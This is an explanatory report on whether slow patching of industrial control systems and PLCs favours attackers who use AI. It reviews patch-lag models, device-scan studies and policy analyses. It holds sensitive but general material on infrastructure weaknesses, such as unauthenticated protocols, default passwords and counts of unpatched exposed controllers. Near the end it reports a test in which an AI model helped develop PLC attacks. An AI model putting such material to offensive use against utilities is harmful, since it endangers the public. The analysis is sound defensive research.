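# Slow-to-patch industrial systems as an advantage for attackers who use AI

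## Why industrial systems go unpatched, and why AI might make that matter more

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a water utility's pumps or an office tower's ventilation. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, such as water treatment or power distribution. Much of this equipment stays in service for decades, and its owners fix many of its software flaws late or never. One argument in the debate over AI and cybersecurity is that if AI makes flaws quick to find and exploit while industrial owners remain slow to fix them, AI should help the attackers of these systems more than the defenders.

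In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level and reports it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors. The PLC starts the pump when the level drops below a set point and stops it when the tank is full. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists filling tanks this way among the tasks PLCs perform, along with dosing chemicals and raising alarms.

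The PLC is an embedded device: it has a built-in computer dedicated to one job, and its owner rarely if ever updates its internal software (firmware). *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes the usual layers of an industrial system, from the bottom up: the physical process, the controllers, the operators' screens and supervisory software, and site-wide systems such as scheduling and engineering workstations. The upper layers often run Windows and a web browser and share the flaws of any office computer. The PLC runs its own firmware, which its owner depends on the manufacturer to fix.

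### From flaw to fix

Suppose the PLC's firmware mishandles a malformed network message, so that anyone who can send one can take over the device. This flaw is a vulnerability, and working code or a procedure that uses it is an exploit. No fix will come if an attacker finds the flaw first and keeps quiet, but if a researcher finds it and reports it to the manufacturer, it normally receives a number in the CVE system, the international register of known vulnerabilities. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can’t Patch My OT Systems!*, explain that 467 organizations, most of them software vendors, can contribute to the register, and that an entry describes a flaw but not how to deal with it. The vendor's advisory provides that guidance, naming the affected versions and usually offering a new release.

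The utility's work begins only then. It has to notice the advisory and find out whether it owns an affected PLC, which is difficult because most organizations struggle to keep a full inventory of their OT. Then it has to test the new firmware and install it. Patch lag is the time between a vulnerability becoming known and its fix reaching a given device, so it continues after the vendor publishes the fix and ends separately for each device. Until it ends, an attacker can reuse a known attack. Rodda and Mavroudis point out that an attacker would have to develop a new attack against an up-to-date device, which would take much more time and skill. Attackers don't exploit every known flaw. Huff and colleagues count over 40,000 new CVEs a year and about 200 with confirmed exploitation.

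Patching can also fail before the owner has anything to install. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, reverse engineered 45 OT product families from ten major vendors and reported the weaknesses they found. One vendor delayed disclosure for months because it had no patch ready. Others denied that certain findings were vulnerabilities and issued no advisory. Incomplete vulnerability records were another problem. Many manufacturers build their controllers around ProConOS, a runtime system (the software that executes a PLC's control program), but earlier CVE entries for ProConOS named only one of them, Phoenix Contact. Owners of the other brands probably never learned that the entries applied to them, and one of the flaws later received a second CVE entry as a problem specific to Yokogawa controllers.

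### What "unpatchable" covers

Sometimes no fix exists because the vendor has closed or stopped supporting the product. Smart Industry's *‘Legacy’ cyber risk* cites OT that still runs Windows NT, which has had no support since 2004. When Huff and colleagues found no vendor advisory for a vulnerability, it was typically because the software had reached the end of its life, as with Adobe Flash.

In other cases the vendor has published a fix, but the owner cannot readily install it. NIST gives the main reasons. Many industrial processes run continuously, so owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead and usually cannot reboot a component just to see whether that helps. Both the vendor and the user need to test an update thoroughly, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. The equipment also stays in use for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary computers.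 *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) adds that the maintenance window may come only once a year, and that operations, safety and maintenance staff must all approve a change, often along with quality and compliance teams. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, also cites the need for safety recertification. Vendor agreements can be an obstacle too, though more to substitutes for the patch than to the patch itself. According to NIST, some agreements forbid third-party security products, and an owner who installs one without approval can lose service support.

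Solsona Zea and colleagues work for a firm that sells OT security, and Palo Alto Networks sells it too, so both gain if the problem looks serious. But NIST has nothing to sell and gives much the same reasons. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much each reason contributes. Rodda and Mavroudis found many outdated devices but only conjecture that downtime and the fear of interrupting operations explain them.

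Some devices are insecure by design, so there is no bug to patch. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that much industrial equipment still uses, cannot check who sent a command. Anyone on the control network can therefore make a PLC switch off a cooling pump, as *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) illustrates. The problem goes beyond old protocols. Of the devices that Wetzels and colleagues examined, 78% lacked cryptographic signatures on their firmware, and none of the systems signed the control programs that engineers load onto them. Researchers at the security firm Forescout, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2022), said such design weaknesses have not always received CVE numbers. They therefore tend to be missing from the lists that owners work from.

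Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few operators use them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to learn why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes their answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as buying it did. Certain protection messages in electrical equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators worry that checking signatures would take too long on weak processors. They also fear that an expired certificate could cause a device to drop a critical safety message.

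The argument about AI applies less well to insecure design than to missing patches. If a PLC carries out every command it receives, an attacker doesn't need AI to find a flaw in it, though AI might still help the attacker reach the network or work out which commands do harm. The same is true of careless configuration. In the 2023 incident behind CISA's alert, the attackers probably got into a water facility's PLC, from a brand whose default password was "1111", through poor password security and a connection to the open internet.

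Owners who cannot patch fall back on compensating controls, which limit the use of a flaw without removing it. The standard control is to isolate the device from other networks. Vendors give little help with this. Huff and colleagues reviewed all 1,391 entries in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited and found that only 13.4% came with advice specific enough to stand in for a patch. They judged that about two thirds of the entries could plausibly occur in OT environments. They then used descriptions of the exploits to derive 252 such measures for 198 vulnerabilities, with network segmentation the most common. They estimated the measures' effectiveness themselves and have not yet tested them on representative equipment.

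### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case that slow patching plus AI favors attackers has five premises:

1. Old industrial code holds many flaws that nobody has yet discovered.
2. AI makes finding and exploiting such flaws cheaper.
3. Fixes reach industrial devices slowly or never.
4. Usable flaws therefore accumulate.
5. Nothing else keeps attackers out: not isolation from other networks, not the need to understand the physical process, not a lack of motive.

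The conclusion is that the balance shifts toward offense.

An AI system that finds vulnerabilities for an attacker can also let a defender find and patch them first, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. This helps defenders less when operators are slow to install patches. A vendor with good AI tools might write a fix in a day, but a utility would still wait for its annual shutdown to install it. Solsona Zea and colleagues accept that AI will speed up the writing of patches, but say the bottleneck is in the plant.

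The average number of open holes in a device is the rate at which usable exploits appear multiplied by the time each fix takes. Suppose, hypothetically, that four new exploits appear each year. If each fix takes three months, the device has one open hole on average. If each fix takes five years, it has twenty. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the quickly patched device goes from one hole to two, and the slowly patched one from twenty to forty. This growth has a limit, because firmware that nobody changes gains no new flaws and the existing ones eventually run out, but the limit for real devices has to be found empirically.

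Unpatched vulnerabilities help attackers only if they can reach the device, so the argument that slow patching favors attackers who use AI depends heavily on the claim that nothing else keeps them out. Isolation has weakened. Early operational technology (OT) stood apart from other networks and ran on specialized hardware, and NIST describes how owners have since connected it to corporate networks and remote access using standard computers and protocols. Many owners now rely on a guarded perimeter around poorly protected equipment, which Rodda and Mavroudis call a "walled garden" with a single point of failure. But a weaker barrier can still stop some attackers, so the argument holds only if the barrier is close to useless or AI is good at getting past it.

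### The case in "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues in a few paragraphs on terrorism that slow patching might give attackers who use AI an advantage. Critical infrastructure often suffers from "patch lag" that leaves software unpatched for years or even decades. The paper gives three causes: the systems must run without interruption, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old software. It contrasts these systems with the Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates and can be more resilient as a result.

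They argue that AI could make this lag more dangerous, because it would let even novices automate the discovery of vulnerabilities and coordinate attacks at scale. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, since a single overlooked one is enough for an attacker. Their examples are of physical harm: hacked thermostats that switch on and off every few minutes could cause power surges that burn out transformers, and false sensor readings at a water plant could hide a dangerous mixture. They say that only highly skilled operatives or states could mount such operations at the time of writing, but that AI could give others the ability. They conclude that offense dominates in this field and that access to AI systems capable of such attacks needs to be restricted.

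The passage is strongest on why patches arrive late, and the causes it gives largely match NIST's. It gives no figures for the lag and does not discuss isolation. Its point about one overlooked flaw is also inconclusive by itself. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists that point among the standard arguments for an attacker's advantage, but it also lists a standard argument for the defender's, that an attacker must get through every layer of defense. Which argument applies to a water utility depends on how many layers the utility has.

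*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) later extended this concern from industry to "trailing-edge organizations" in general, meaning those that rely on legacy software and have poorly staffed security teams.

### A shift in the balance, and the evidence for it

The offense-defense balance is how much a given technology or investment helps attackers compared with defenders. Scholars of war first used the idea to judge how likely states were to attack one another. Lohn observes that people in cybersecurity have measured it by money spent, damage done, coercive influence and inconvenience, which can give different results. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or that deciding who is ahead would be very useful. The better question is whether AI shifts the balance, and in which direction.

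The two questions can have different answers. If one attack in a thousand on a utility succeeds today and AI raises this to one in two hundred, the balance has moved sharply toward offense, but the defenders still win 199 times out of 200. The five premises, if true, establish that the balance shifts toward offense for slowly patched equipment. They do not establish the stronger claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that offense "dominates".

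Direct evidence of undiscovered flaws in old code comes from people or AI systems searching that code. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites searches by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed in April 2026, some of them in code decades old. Success against widely used software may not carry over fully to PLCs. Wetzels and colleagues found so many different operating systems and processors in OT firmware that reverse engineering it cost more and was hard to scale. Tests on industrial targets, including cyber ranges (simulated networks on which people practice or measure attacks), are needed to find out whether AI removes that cost.

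Scans of the public internet can help show how slowly devices are patched, because many devices reveal their firmware version when queried. Researchers who have compared these versions with the dates of known vulnerabilities report long lags. The scans miss devices behind firewalls, which may be better or worse maintained. Whether slow patching causes usable flaws to accumulate depends on the combined rates of discovery, repair and exploitation, so studying it requires mathematical models as well as counts.

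The claim that nothing else keeps attackers out is the hardest to test. Incident records show which barriers attackers have got past and what they did afterwards. But a shortage of serious incidents could mean either that isolation and the need for process knowledge are holding attackers back, or only that few people with the necessary skill have so far wanted to disrupt a town's water supply. Easier exploits might change little in the first case, but AI that spreads the skill more widely could change a good deal in the second.

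## What models and policy analyses say about slow patching

How many devices an attacker can break into through a newly disclosed flaw depends on how soon the vendor writes a patch, how soon owners install it, and how soon somebody writes an exploit. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, combined these three delays in a mathematical model. They used it to compare what happens when technology shortens each delay.

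### The race between patches and exploits

The model follows one vulnerability from the day it becomes public. The vendor already has a patch by then for about 78% of vulnerabilities, and the model covers only the other 22%. Among these, the share with a patch after t days is 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57), so half have one within about ten days. Because the exponent of 0.57 is below 1, the longer a flaw has gone without a patch, the less likely the vendor is to release one on any given day.

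Owners then have to install the patch. Lohn and Jackson model the share of systems that have it t days after its release as 1 − e^(−t/144), so an unpatched system has the same chance of receiving the patch every day, about 1 in 144. They chose 144 so that half of all systems have the patch after 100 days, a typical result in earlier measurements.

Lohn and Jackson modeled how quickly attackers write exploits by fitting a curve to ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits. In their model, the share of vulnerabilities with an exploit after t days is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t), which reaches about half by day 50. They found that a private exploit developer had worked at a similar pace.

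Nobody can install a patch before it exists, so the model adds the first two delays to get the share of systems still unpatched on each day. It then multiplies this by the share of vulnerabilities with an exploit to get the share of systems that are exploitable. That share peaks at about 41% on day 55, when about 78% of systems are unpatched and about 52% of vulnerabilities have an exploit. After a year it is down to 8.5%.

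A policy brief by Lohn and Jackson under the same title gives the effect of speeding up each step:

| Change | Peak exploitable share | Exploitable share on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners install patches five times faster | About 25% lower | About a quarter of the original |
| Vendors write patches instantly | About 13% lower | About 20% lower |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 100%, on the day of disclosure | About 60% higher |
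| Vendors and attackers both write instantly | 100%, on the day of disclosure | About 30% higher |

Under the published parameters, faster installation would reduce exposure on day 100 from about 37% to about 10%, or roughly fourfold. The brief describes this as a decrease "by 400 percent", but exposure cannot fall by more than 100%.

In Lohn and Jackson's model, attackers gain an advantage if AI speeds up patch writing and exploit writing equally, because owners still take months to install the patches. This result supports the argument that slow patching favors attackers who use AI, but the data come from ordinary computers and from years before AI could write exploits. The model also treats the delays as independent of one another and counts a system as exploitable whether or not an attacker can reach it. Lohn and Jackson say the inputs are too uncertain for precise projections.

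### A worked example for slow devices

If owners update 25% of their devices in four years, a figure that comes from measurements of deployed industrial equipment, the time constant in the installation formula has to be about 5,080 days instead of 144. The time constant is also the average time a device stays unpatched, so that average rises from under five months to about 14 years.

| | Ordinary computers | Slow industrial devices |
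|---|---|---|
| Time constant | 144 days | About 5,080 days |
| Still unpatched after a year | 8% | 93% |
| Share of total exposure time that falls in the first 50 days | 29% | 1% |

The last row implies that if AI lets attackers write an exploit on day 0 instead of day 50, they gain up to 29% of the total exposure time on ordinary computers, but only 1% on the slow devices. Faster exploit writing therefore adds little against the devices that owners patch most slowly. It could still matter if the owner plans to isolate the device when the advisory comes out, because attackers with a same-day exploit might strike before the device is isolated.

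Attackers gain more if AI finds additional flaws or writes exploits that nobody would otherwise have written. Lohn and Jackson's fit implies that the private developer did not write exploits for about 80 of some 240 vulnerabilities. An exploit for an obscure controller may not be worth weeks of an expert's time, but it could be worth writing if AI cuts the cost to a few dollars. That exploit would keep working for years on a device that is slow to be patched.

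In the same example, if owners installed patches five times faster, the average exposure would fall to under three years, but about 70% of the devices would still be unpatched after a year.

These numbers assume that the daily chance of a patch never changes. But some devices will never be patched, and others will be retired first, since industrial equipment often lasts only 10 to 15 years. The example also leaves out the exploit curve, which is unusable over such long periods. The curve peaks at about 80% near day 442 and then falls, but the share of vulnerabilities that have an exploit cannot shrink.

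### Whether the flaws run out

The number of flaws that accumulate on a device also depends on how long people and AI systems keep finding new ones. In a second model, Lohn and Jackson set the rate of discovery at C × t^(−α), where t is the number of weeks spent searching, C is the rate in the first week, and α measures how quickly the rate falls.

The total number of discoveries approaches a fixed limit if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. Simple fuzzing, in which a program feeds random variations of an input to other software to see what crashes it, has an α between 2 and 4. Groups of people whom software companies pay for finding flaws have an α of about 0.4.

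With Lohn and Jackson's estimates for C, the fuzzer starts at about 85 bugs a week, but after ten weeks it finds fewer than one every ten weeks. The humans start at six a week and still find about one every two weeks after ten years. A hypothetical AI system that starts at the human rate but has an α of 0.04 would find almost five a week after ten years.

Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster discovery tools help defenders, who can use them to remove flaws before releasing a product. More creative tools, which have a lower α, might do more harm than good because they keep finding flaws after the release. Even the faster tools come too late to help in this way with a controller that has been in service since 2010.

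A program has a finite number of flaws, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge, so discoveries must eventually slow down. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used this limit to reach a more hopeful result about what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, summarizes their result. When investment is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds and extra investment helps the attacker. Once investment is high enough for the defender to find nearly every flaw, extra investment helps the defender.

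The result assumes that defenders fix what they find. A simplified example, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose a controller's firmware has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share p of them. If a share q of the defender's fixes reaches the device, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − qp) usable flaws on average.

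| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix reaches the device | Usable flaws if one fix in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 82 |
| 100% | 0 | 90 |

In this illustration, the advantage shifts to the defender only if more than half of the fixes are installed. If all of them are installed, better searching for vulnerabilities by both sides eventually leaves the attacker with none to exploit, but if only one in ten is installed, it helps only the attacker.

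Murphy and Stone note that real systems are rarely static, because updates and new functions bring new flaws. Old firmware better fits the assumption that the supply of flaws is finite, but it stays unchanged because nobody installs the fixes. Defenders who look for flaws in it may even help attackers, who can compare the patched version with the old one to find the flaw.

Counting usable flaws can also overstate the danger. An attacker who already has one reliable way into a controller gains little from a second, and many industrial devices have had known flaws for years. AI discovery increases the risk most for devices that had no usable exploit before.

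### Advantages that do not depend on patches

Several of the arguments Lohn collected in 2025 are reasons to think defenders will remain slow even if AI does the technical work quickly. A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Defenders also need approval to buy tools, hire staff or wipe a compromised machine. Attackers face less bureaucracy, and a failed attempt usually does them less harm, though it can give them away.

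Obscurity has given industrial systems some protection. Lohn expects AI to give attackers rare knowledge of specialized equipment and to help them work out which actions would do the most damage. Operators would gain less from the same knowledge because they already understand their own plants. An autonomous AI agent could also operate inside an isolated control network, where its owner cannot send it instructions. But it would have to run on the computers it found there, and Lohn points out that these may be too weak for a capable model.

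Hard-to-patch flaws also make it safer for attackers to share their tools. Normally, an attacker who shares an exploit risks alerting defenders, who then patch the flaw. Lohn observes that this risk is smaller for hardware flaws, which are difficult to patch. The same reasoning applies to a PLC whose owner will not update it for ten years.

But defenders have the advantage of deciding which devices to connect, who can log in and which functions to automate, and they can keep manual controls for emergencies. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, has argued for more than a decade that engineers should redesign critical infrastructure so that a cyberattack cannot cause the most catastrophic failures. For example, a mechanical overflow valve on a water tank works whatever the PLC commands.

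Disconnecting a system can also give its operator time to patch it. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, describes an investment bank that cut off its internet access for a week in January 2003 while it patched the flaw exploited by the SQL Slammer worm. Healey expects AI to bring back incidents like this in the near term, driven more by widespread vulnerabilities than by deception. The bank needed only a week, but a plant that patches once a year would have to stay disconnected for months.

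Lohn thinks AI could make good defenses affordable for organizations that cannot hire experts, including much of critical infrastructure. If expert-level AI were widely available, a small utility could configure its systems as well as the best-defended large companies do. It might become a harder target than those companies because it has fewer systems to attack. AI could also test updates and predict how they will affect the rest of a plant, and Lohn expects this to help more than using AI to write patches faster. But owners might also use AI to replace manual controls and the people who know how to use them, which would leave them without a fallback in an attack.

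Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors offense or defense, but is more pessimistic about flaws that are difficult to patch. If AI finds many of these, defenders may struggle to keep up even with quick patches, and would need AI to help them design less vulnerable systems. Industrial owners get those better designs only when they replace their equipment.

### Organizations that have not needed to defend themselves

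The defensive measures that Lohn describes help only if operators adopt them, and Murphy and Stone doubt that many will. The organizations they call "trailing-edge" spend little on security because they do not expect anyone to attack them. So far most have been right, because skilled attackers are scarce and have more lucrative targets. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

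Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by making each additional attack easier. An AI system can run more of the attack without supervision, people with less training can launch one, and investigators have fewer human habits to trace. Attackers may then target small utilities that were never worth a week of an expert's time, because an AI agent could do the work in an afternoon. This fits the worked example above, in which developing exploits for neglected devices cheaply mattered more than developing them quickly.

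Most of their evidence comes from ordinary businesses, but one case involves industrial equipment. Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, was a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. Users of the affected web servers could quickly install a simple fix, but owners of industrial control systems with a built-in web interface had to wait for the manufacturer to adopt the new web server, rebuild the firmware, test it and send it out. This took weeks, and it never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

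Murphy and Stone also say AI could help these organizations keep an inventory of their equipment and work out which new vulnerabilities affect it. They expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their networks. But every company's network is different, so each has to pay to adapt the tools to its own systems. They predict that many will start only after a serious attack, when security specialists may be in short supply.

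### What the policy institutions conclude

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by a US scientific advisory body, predicts that AI will favor attackers in the near term and may favor defenders later. According to the report, attackers can readily compress their work into fewer steps and less time. Defenders' work, including patch deployment, is harder to compress because they have to coordinate many teams and avoid breaking anything. In the longer term, defenders could use AI to continuously find flaws, patch them and watch for intruders.

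The report's summary discusses organizations in general, not legacy equipment specifically. Its near-term reasoning applies more strongly than its long-term hope to a plant with one maintenance shutdown a year, because such a plant could use AI to monitor its network continuously but could not patch continuously. Paul England, a co-author quoted in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), says the central task is to shorten the interval between the near-term and long-term periods. That interval could be long for industrial equipment because owners replace it so rarely.

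The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says that the net advantage between attackers and defenders is "not predetermined" and that decisions about how to develop and deploy AI can shape it.

Publications from RAND, a US research institute, are closer to the National Academies' near-term view. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) says that attackers already exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure faster than defenders can address them, and that AI is accelerating this. Unpatched software is one of the weaknesses it lists, along with misconfigured systems, excessive user privileges and poor monitoring. In its opening example, attackers got in through a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which no software patch would have fixed. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend making critical infrastructure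 more resilient, which would help regardless of which weakness an attacker used.

Other analysts doubt that a lack of exploitable flaws is the main reason the most serious attacks haven't happened. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also for RAND, argues that the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI will ease. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, the AI policy research organization GovAI considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. It estimates that this would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. It finds no single technical bottleneck to such an attack and identifies operational capacity as the main constraint.

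If Sulmeyer and GovAI are right, AI that can plan and run a large operation would do more to make a national blackout possible than AI that finds another flaw in a PLC. An attack on one town's water supply takes far less organization, so an unpatched controller could matter more there.

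## Measurements of how long industrial devices stay unpatched, and whether they are attacked

Many industrial devices report their firmware version to anyone who queries them over the internet. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, used these replies to track more than 10,000 devices over four years. They found that owners rarely update the devices, but they also found almost no criminals attacking them, which counts against the argument that slow patching favors attackers.

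### Following the same devices for four years

The replies came from Shodan and Censys, two search engines that scan the internet and store what each device sends back. Dodson and colleagues needed a unique identifier to track each device over time. Most Allen-Bradley PLCs and about 30% of Siemens PLCs report a unique serial number. Tridium's building controllers do not, but their owners usually name them, and about 90% had a unique name. The researchers used quarterly Censys snapshots from December 2015 to March 2020, along with Shodan's records, to look for changes in each device's reported firmware version.

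| Manufacturer | Type of device | Share with any firmware update | Share that owners replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | PLC | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Allen-Bradley | PLC | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Tridium | Building controller | 22% (Shodan) to 30% (Censys) | 5.7% |

The worked example in the previous section assumed that owners update 25% of devices in four years, which is roughly right for building controllers but far too high for PLCs. With the Allen-Bradley figure, the same formula gives an average wait of about 220 years, so owners nearly always retire a PLC before they update it.

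The true four-year share is probably somewhat higher, because many devices were visible for only part of the study. More than a third of the Allen-Bradley PLCs, for example, appeared in the data for a year or less. But even if the share were five times higher, the average wait would still be about 40 years.

Dodson and colleagues suggest two reasons why building controllers did better, though they tested neither. First, a building controller sits at the center of its system, so it may be easier to reach, and its owner may be better able to predict what an update will affect. Second, maintenance contracts differ. A contractor who looks after a whole building system can install an update and test everything connected to it, while one who looks after a single PLC may have no responsibility for the rest of the plant.

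Over 70% of the building controllers that Shodan found ran firmware with a known critical flaw that could give an attacker full administrative control. Owners were also connecting new devices with the latest firmware directly to the internet.

### Other measurements of patch lag

An earlier study, *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017), analyzed more than 100,000 internet-exposed devices and found much faster patching. According to the conference abstract, fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a vulnerability's disclosure. Another version of the abstract gives the share as about 50%, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

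The lower figure is close to what Lohn and Jackson's patching model gives for ordinary computers, about 34% after 60 days. If it held for industrial equipment in general, that equipment would not be much slower to get patched than ordinary computers. Dodson and colleagues' results for PLCs suggest that it is slower. Different product mixes might explain part of the gap, since in their data building controllers were at least twelve times as likely as PLCs to receive an update. Dodson and colleagues also provide the better evidence about individual PLCs, because they followed identified devices and published results for each manufacturer.

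In the most recent of these studies, a single snapshot, Rodda and Mavroudis searched Shodan for 15 industrial protocols and found 68,243 exposed devices. About 1,200 were Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely. The flaw had been public for more than seven years. Nearly 200 devices lacked a July 2021 fix for another flaw, which lets an attacker read and change the controller's stored values. Rockwell still offered the vulnerable version for download and did not appear to have issued a security warning about it.

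Rodda and Mavroudis judged that owners update Siemens controllers more regularly than other brands, although about half of the Siemens controllers they found were unpatched. This seems to contradict the 0.5% in the earlier study. But a snapshot doesn't show whether a controller's owner updated it or it left the factory with newer firmware. Dodson and colleagues saw many new devices arrive with recent firmware, so a group of devices can look better maintained over time even if nobody updates any of them.

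### Flaws that arrive without a patch

Dragos (2026), which sells OT security products, reports that 26% of advisories in 2025 contained no patch or other mitigation from the vendor. The company's blog post on the same annual report, *Launched* (2026), puts the share at 25%.

Patches seem to have been scarcer in the past. *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (2013), a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites a January 2012 count in which fewer than half of 364 publicly known industrial vulnerabilities had a patch. It also cites a US official's statement that 60% of control-system patches in 2011 failed to fix the reported flaw. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the older count covers individual vulnerabilities and the newer one covers advisories.

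The number of known flaws has grown. Forescout (2026), another security vendor, counts 508 industrial advisories from CISA in 2025, covering 2,155 vulnerabilities, up from 67 advisories covering 103 vulnerabilities in 2011. Owners who rely on CISA's advisories miss many other vulnerabilities. Only 22% of the industrial vulnerabilities that vendors and national response teams published themselves in 2025 also had a CISA advisory, down from 58% the year before.

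SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, a trade press article on the Dragos data, gives a median of 24 days in 2025 from the disclosure of a vulnerability to a public exploit. Most PLCs stay unpatched for far longer.

### What internet scans miss

All three device studies miss equipment behind firewalls. That equipment may be better maintained, because owners who take care to hide a controller may also take care to update it, but owners who trust the firewall may see less need to patch. Dodson and colleagues did not measure patching inside closed networks, but they expect it to be slow there too, because updates also have to pass through integrators, outside contractors and testing.

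Scans also give poor estimates of how many devices are exposed. Shodan and Censys looked for BACnet, a common building protocol, only on its usual port, but an earlier study found about half of exposed BACnet devices on other ports. Scans can also overcount. On one day in June 2019, Shodan returned 55,989 results for the port that Allen-Bradley controllers use, but only 8,501 replied in the right protocol. Some apparent controllers are decoys, and Rodda and Mavroudis warn that Shodan labels only those with familiar signatures.

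Totals depend heavily on method. Bitsight, which sells services that measure companies' exposure, reports more than twice Rodda and Mavroudis's total in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*. Its later *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* describes the count as flat but finds more devices offering extra services, such as web and file servers, which can have their own flaws.

### The missing attacks

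By 2020, researchers had been warning for nearly a decade that criminals would attack exposed industrial devices. Dodson and colleagues looked for these attacks in three places.

The study began with a year of data, from March 2018 to March 2019, from 120 honeypots that the security company SecuriOT ran in 22 countries. Honeypots are decoys that imitate real devices and record what visitors do. Of about 80,000 interactions, around 1,000 tried to change how the equipment behaved. All but nine of those came from variants of Mirai, malware that takes over routers and webcams, trying to log in to a decoy router. The other nine used industrial protocols, either to overload the device or to replay commands to it.

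The researchers then searched more than 70 million posts written on criminal hacking forums over more than ten years. Industrial terms appeared in over 13,000 posts, but fewer than 30 threads of interest remained after the researchers removed irrelevant material. These included tutorials on using Shodan and videos of people changing thermostats through a web page. Nobody seemed to be building or selling tools for attacking industrial devices at scale.

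Finally, they checked whether Mirai had spread to industrial equipment. Fewer than 1% of the addresses with an infected machine also answered as an industrial device. None of the infected machines was searching for industrial targets, so they were probably ordinary routers that shared an address with an industrial device.

This is good evidence that criminals were not attacking industrial devices on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about targeted attacks, because a state that wants to damage a particular substation has no reason to attack a random decoy or discuss its plans on a public forum. The forum search also left out posts in Russian. The best-known attacks on industrial sites, such as Stuxnet, fell outside the study because the attackers reached the controllers through Windows computers.

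The data are also old. Dragos reported that in 2025, politically motivated hackers increasingly targeted exposed operator screens and open Modbus connections. A group that Dragos links to the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 spent several months scanning industrial devices in the United States. Dragos also counted 3,300 industrial organizations hit by ransomware that year. Many of those attacks disrupted production by locking the Windows servers that run industrial software, without needing to break into a PLC.

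### Why criminals stayed away, and what AI could change

Dodson and colleagues explain the lack of attacks by comparing industrial devices with the targets of past mass attacks, including Mirai and the WannaCry ransomware. Like those targets, exposed industrial devices stay online for years, have known flaws and rarely receive patches. But they are too varied, too expensive to attack and not profitable enough for mass attacks.

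The roughly 100,000 exposed devices known at the time came from dozens of manufacturers, each with its own hardware and software. Each manufacturer accounted for fewer than 10,000 of them, whereas there were 2.5 billion Android devices. An attacker might buy thousands of dollars of test equipment and then spend months of expert work developing an exploit that worked against only a few hundred targets.

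Criminals would gain little from attacking a PLC, which has little computing power to steal and seldom holds files that anyone would pay to recover. If ransomware locked one, the plant could replace it like any broken part. Malware hidden on a controller might also reveal itself by accidentally disturbing the physical process. Courts have convicted people for attacking industrial systems, while many ordinary cybercriminals go unpunished.

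AI could most directly reduce the expertise that attackers need. In a test described in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attacks on PLCs of a kind that water utilities use. Security specialists quoted in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) also expect AI to weaken the protection that specialized equipment has had, though some of them work for firms that sell security services. The variety of devices would also matter less if an AI system could easily adapt an exploit from one device model to the next.

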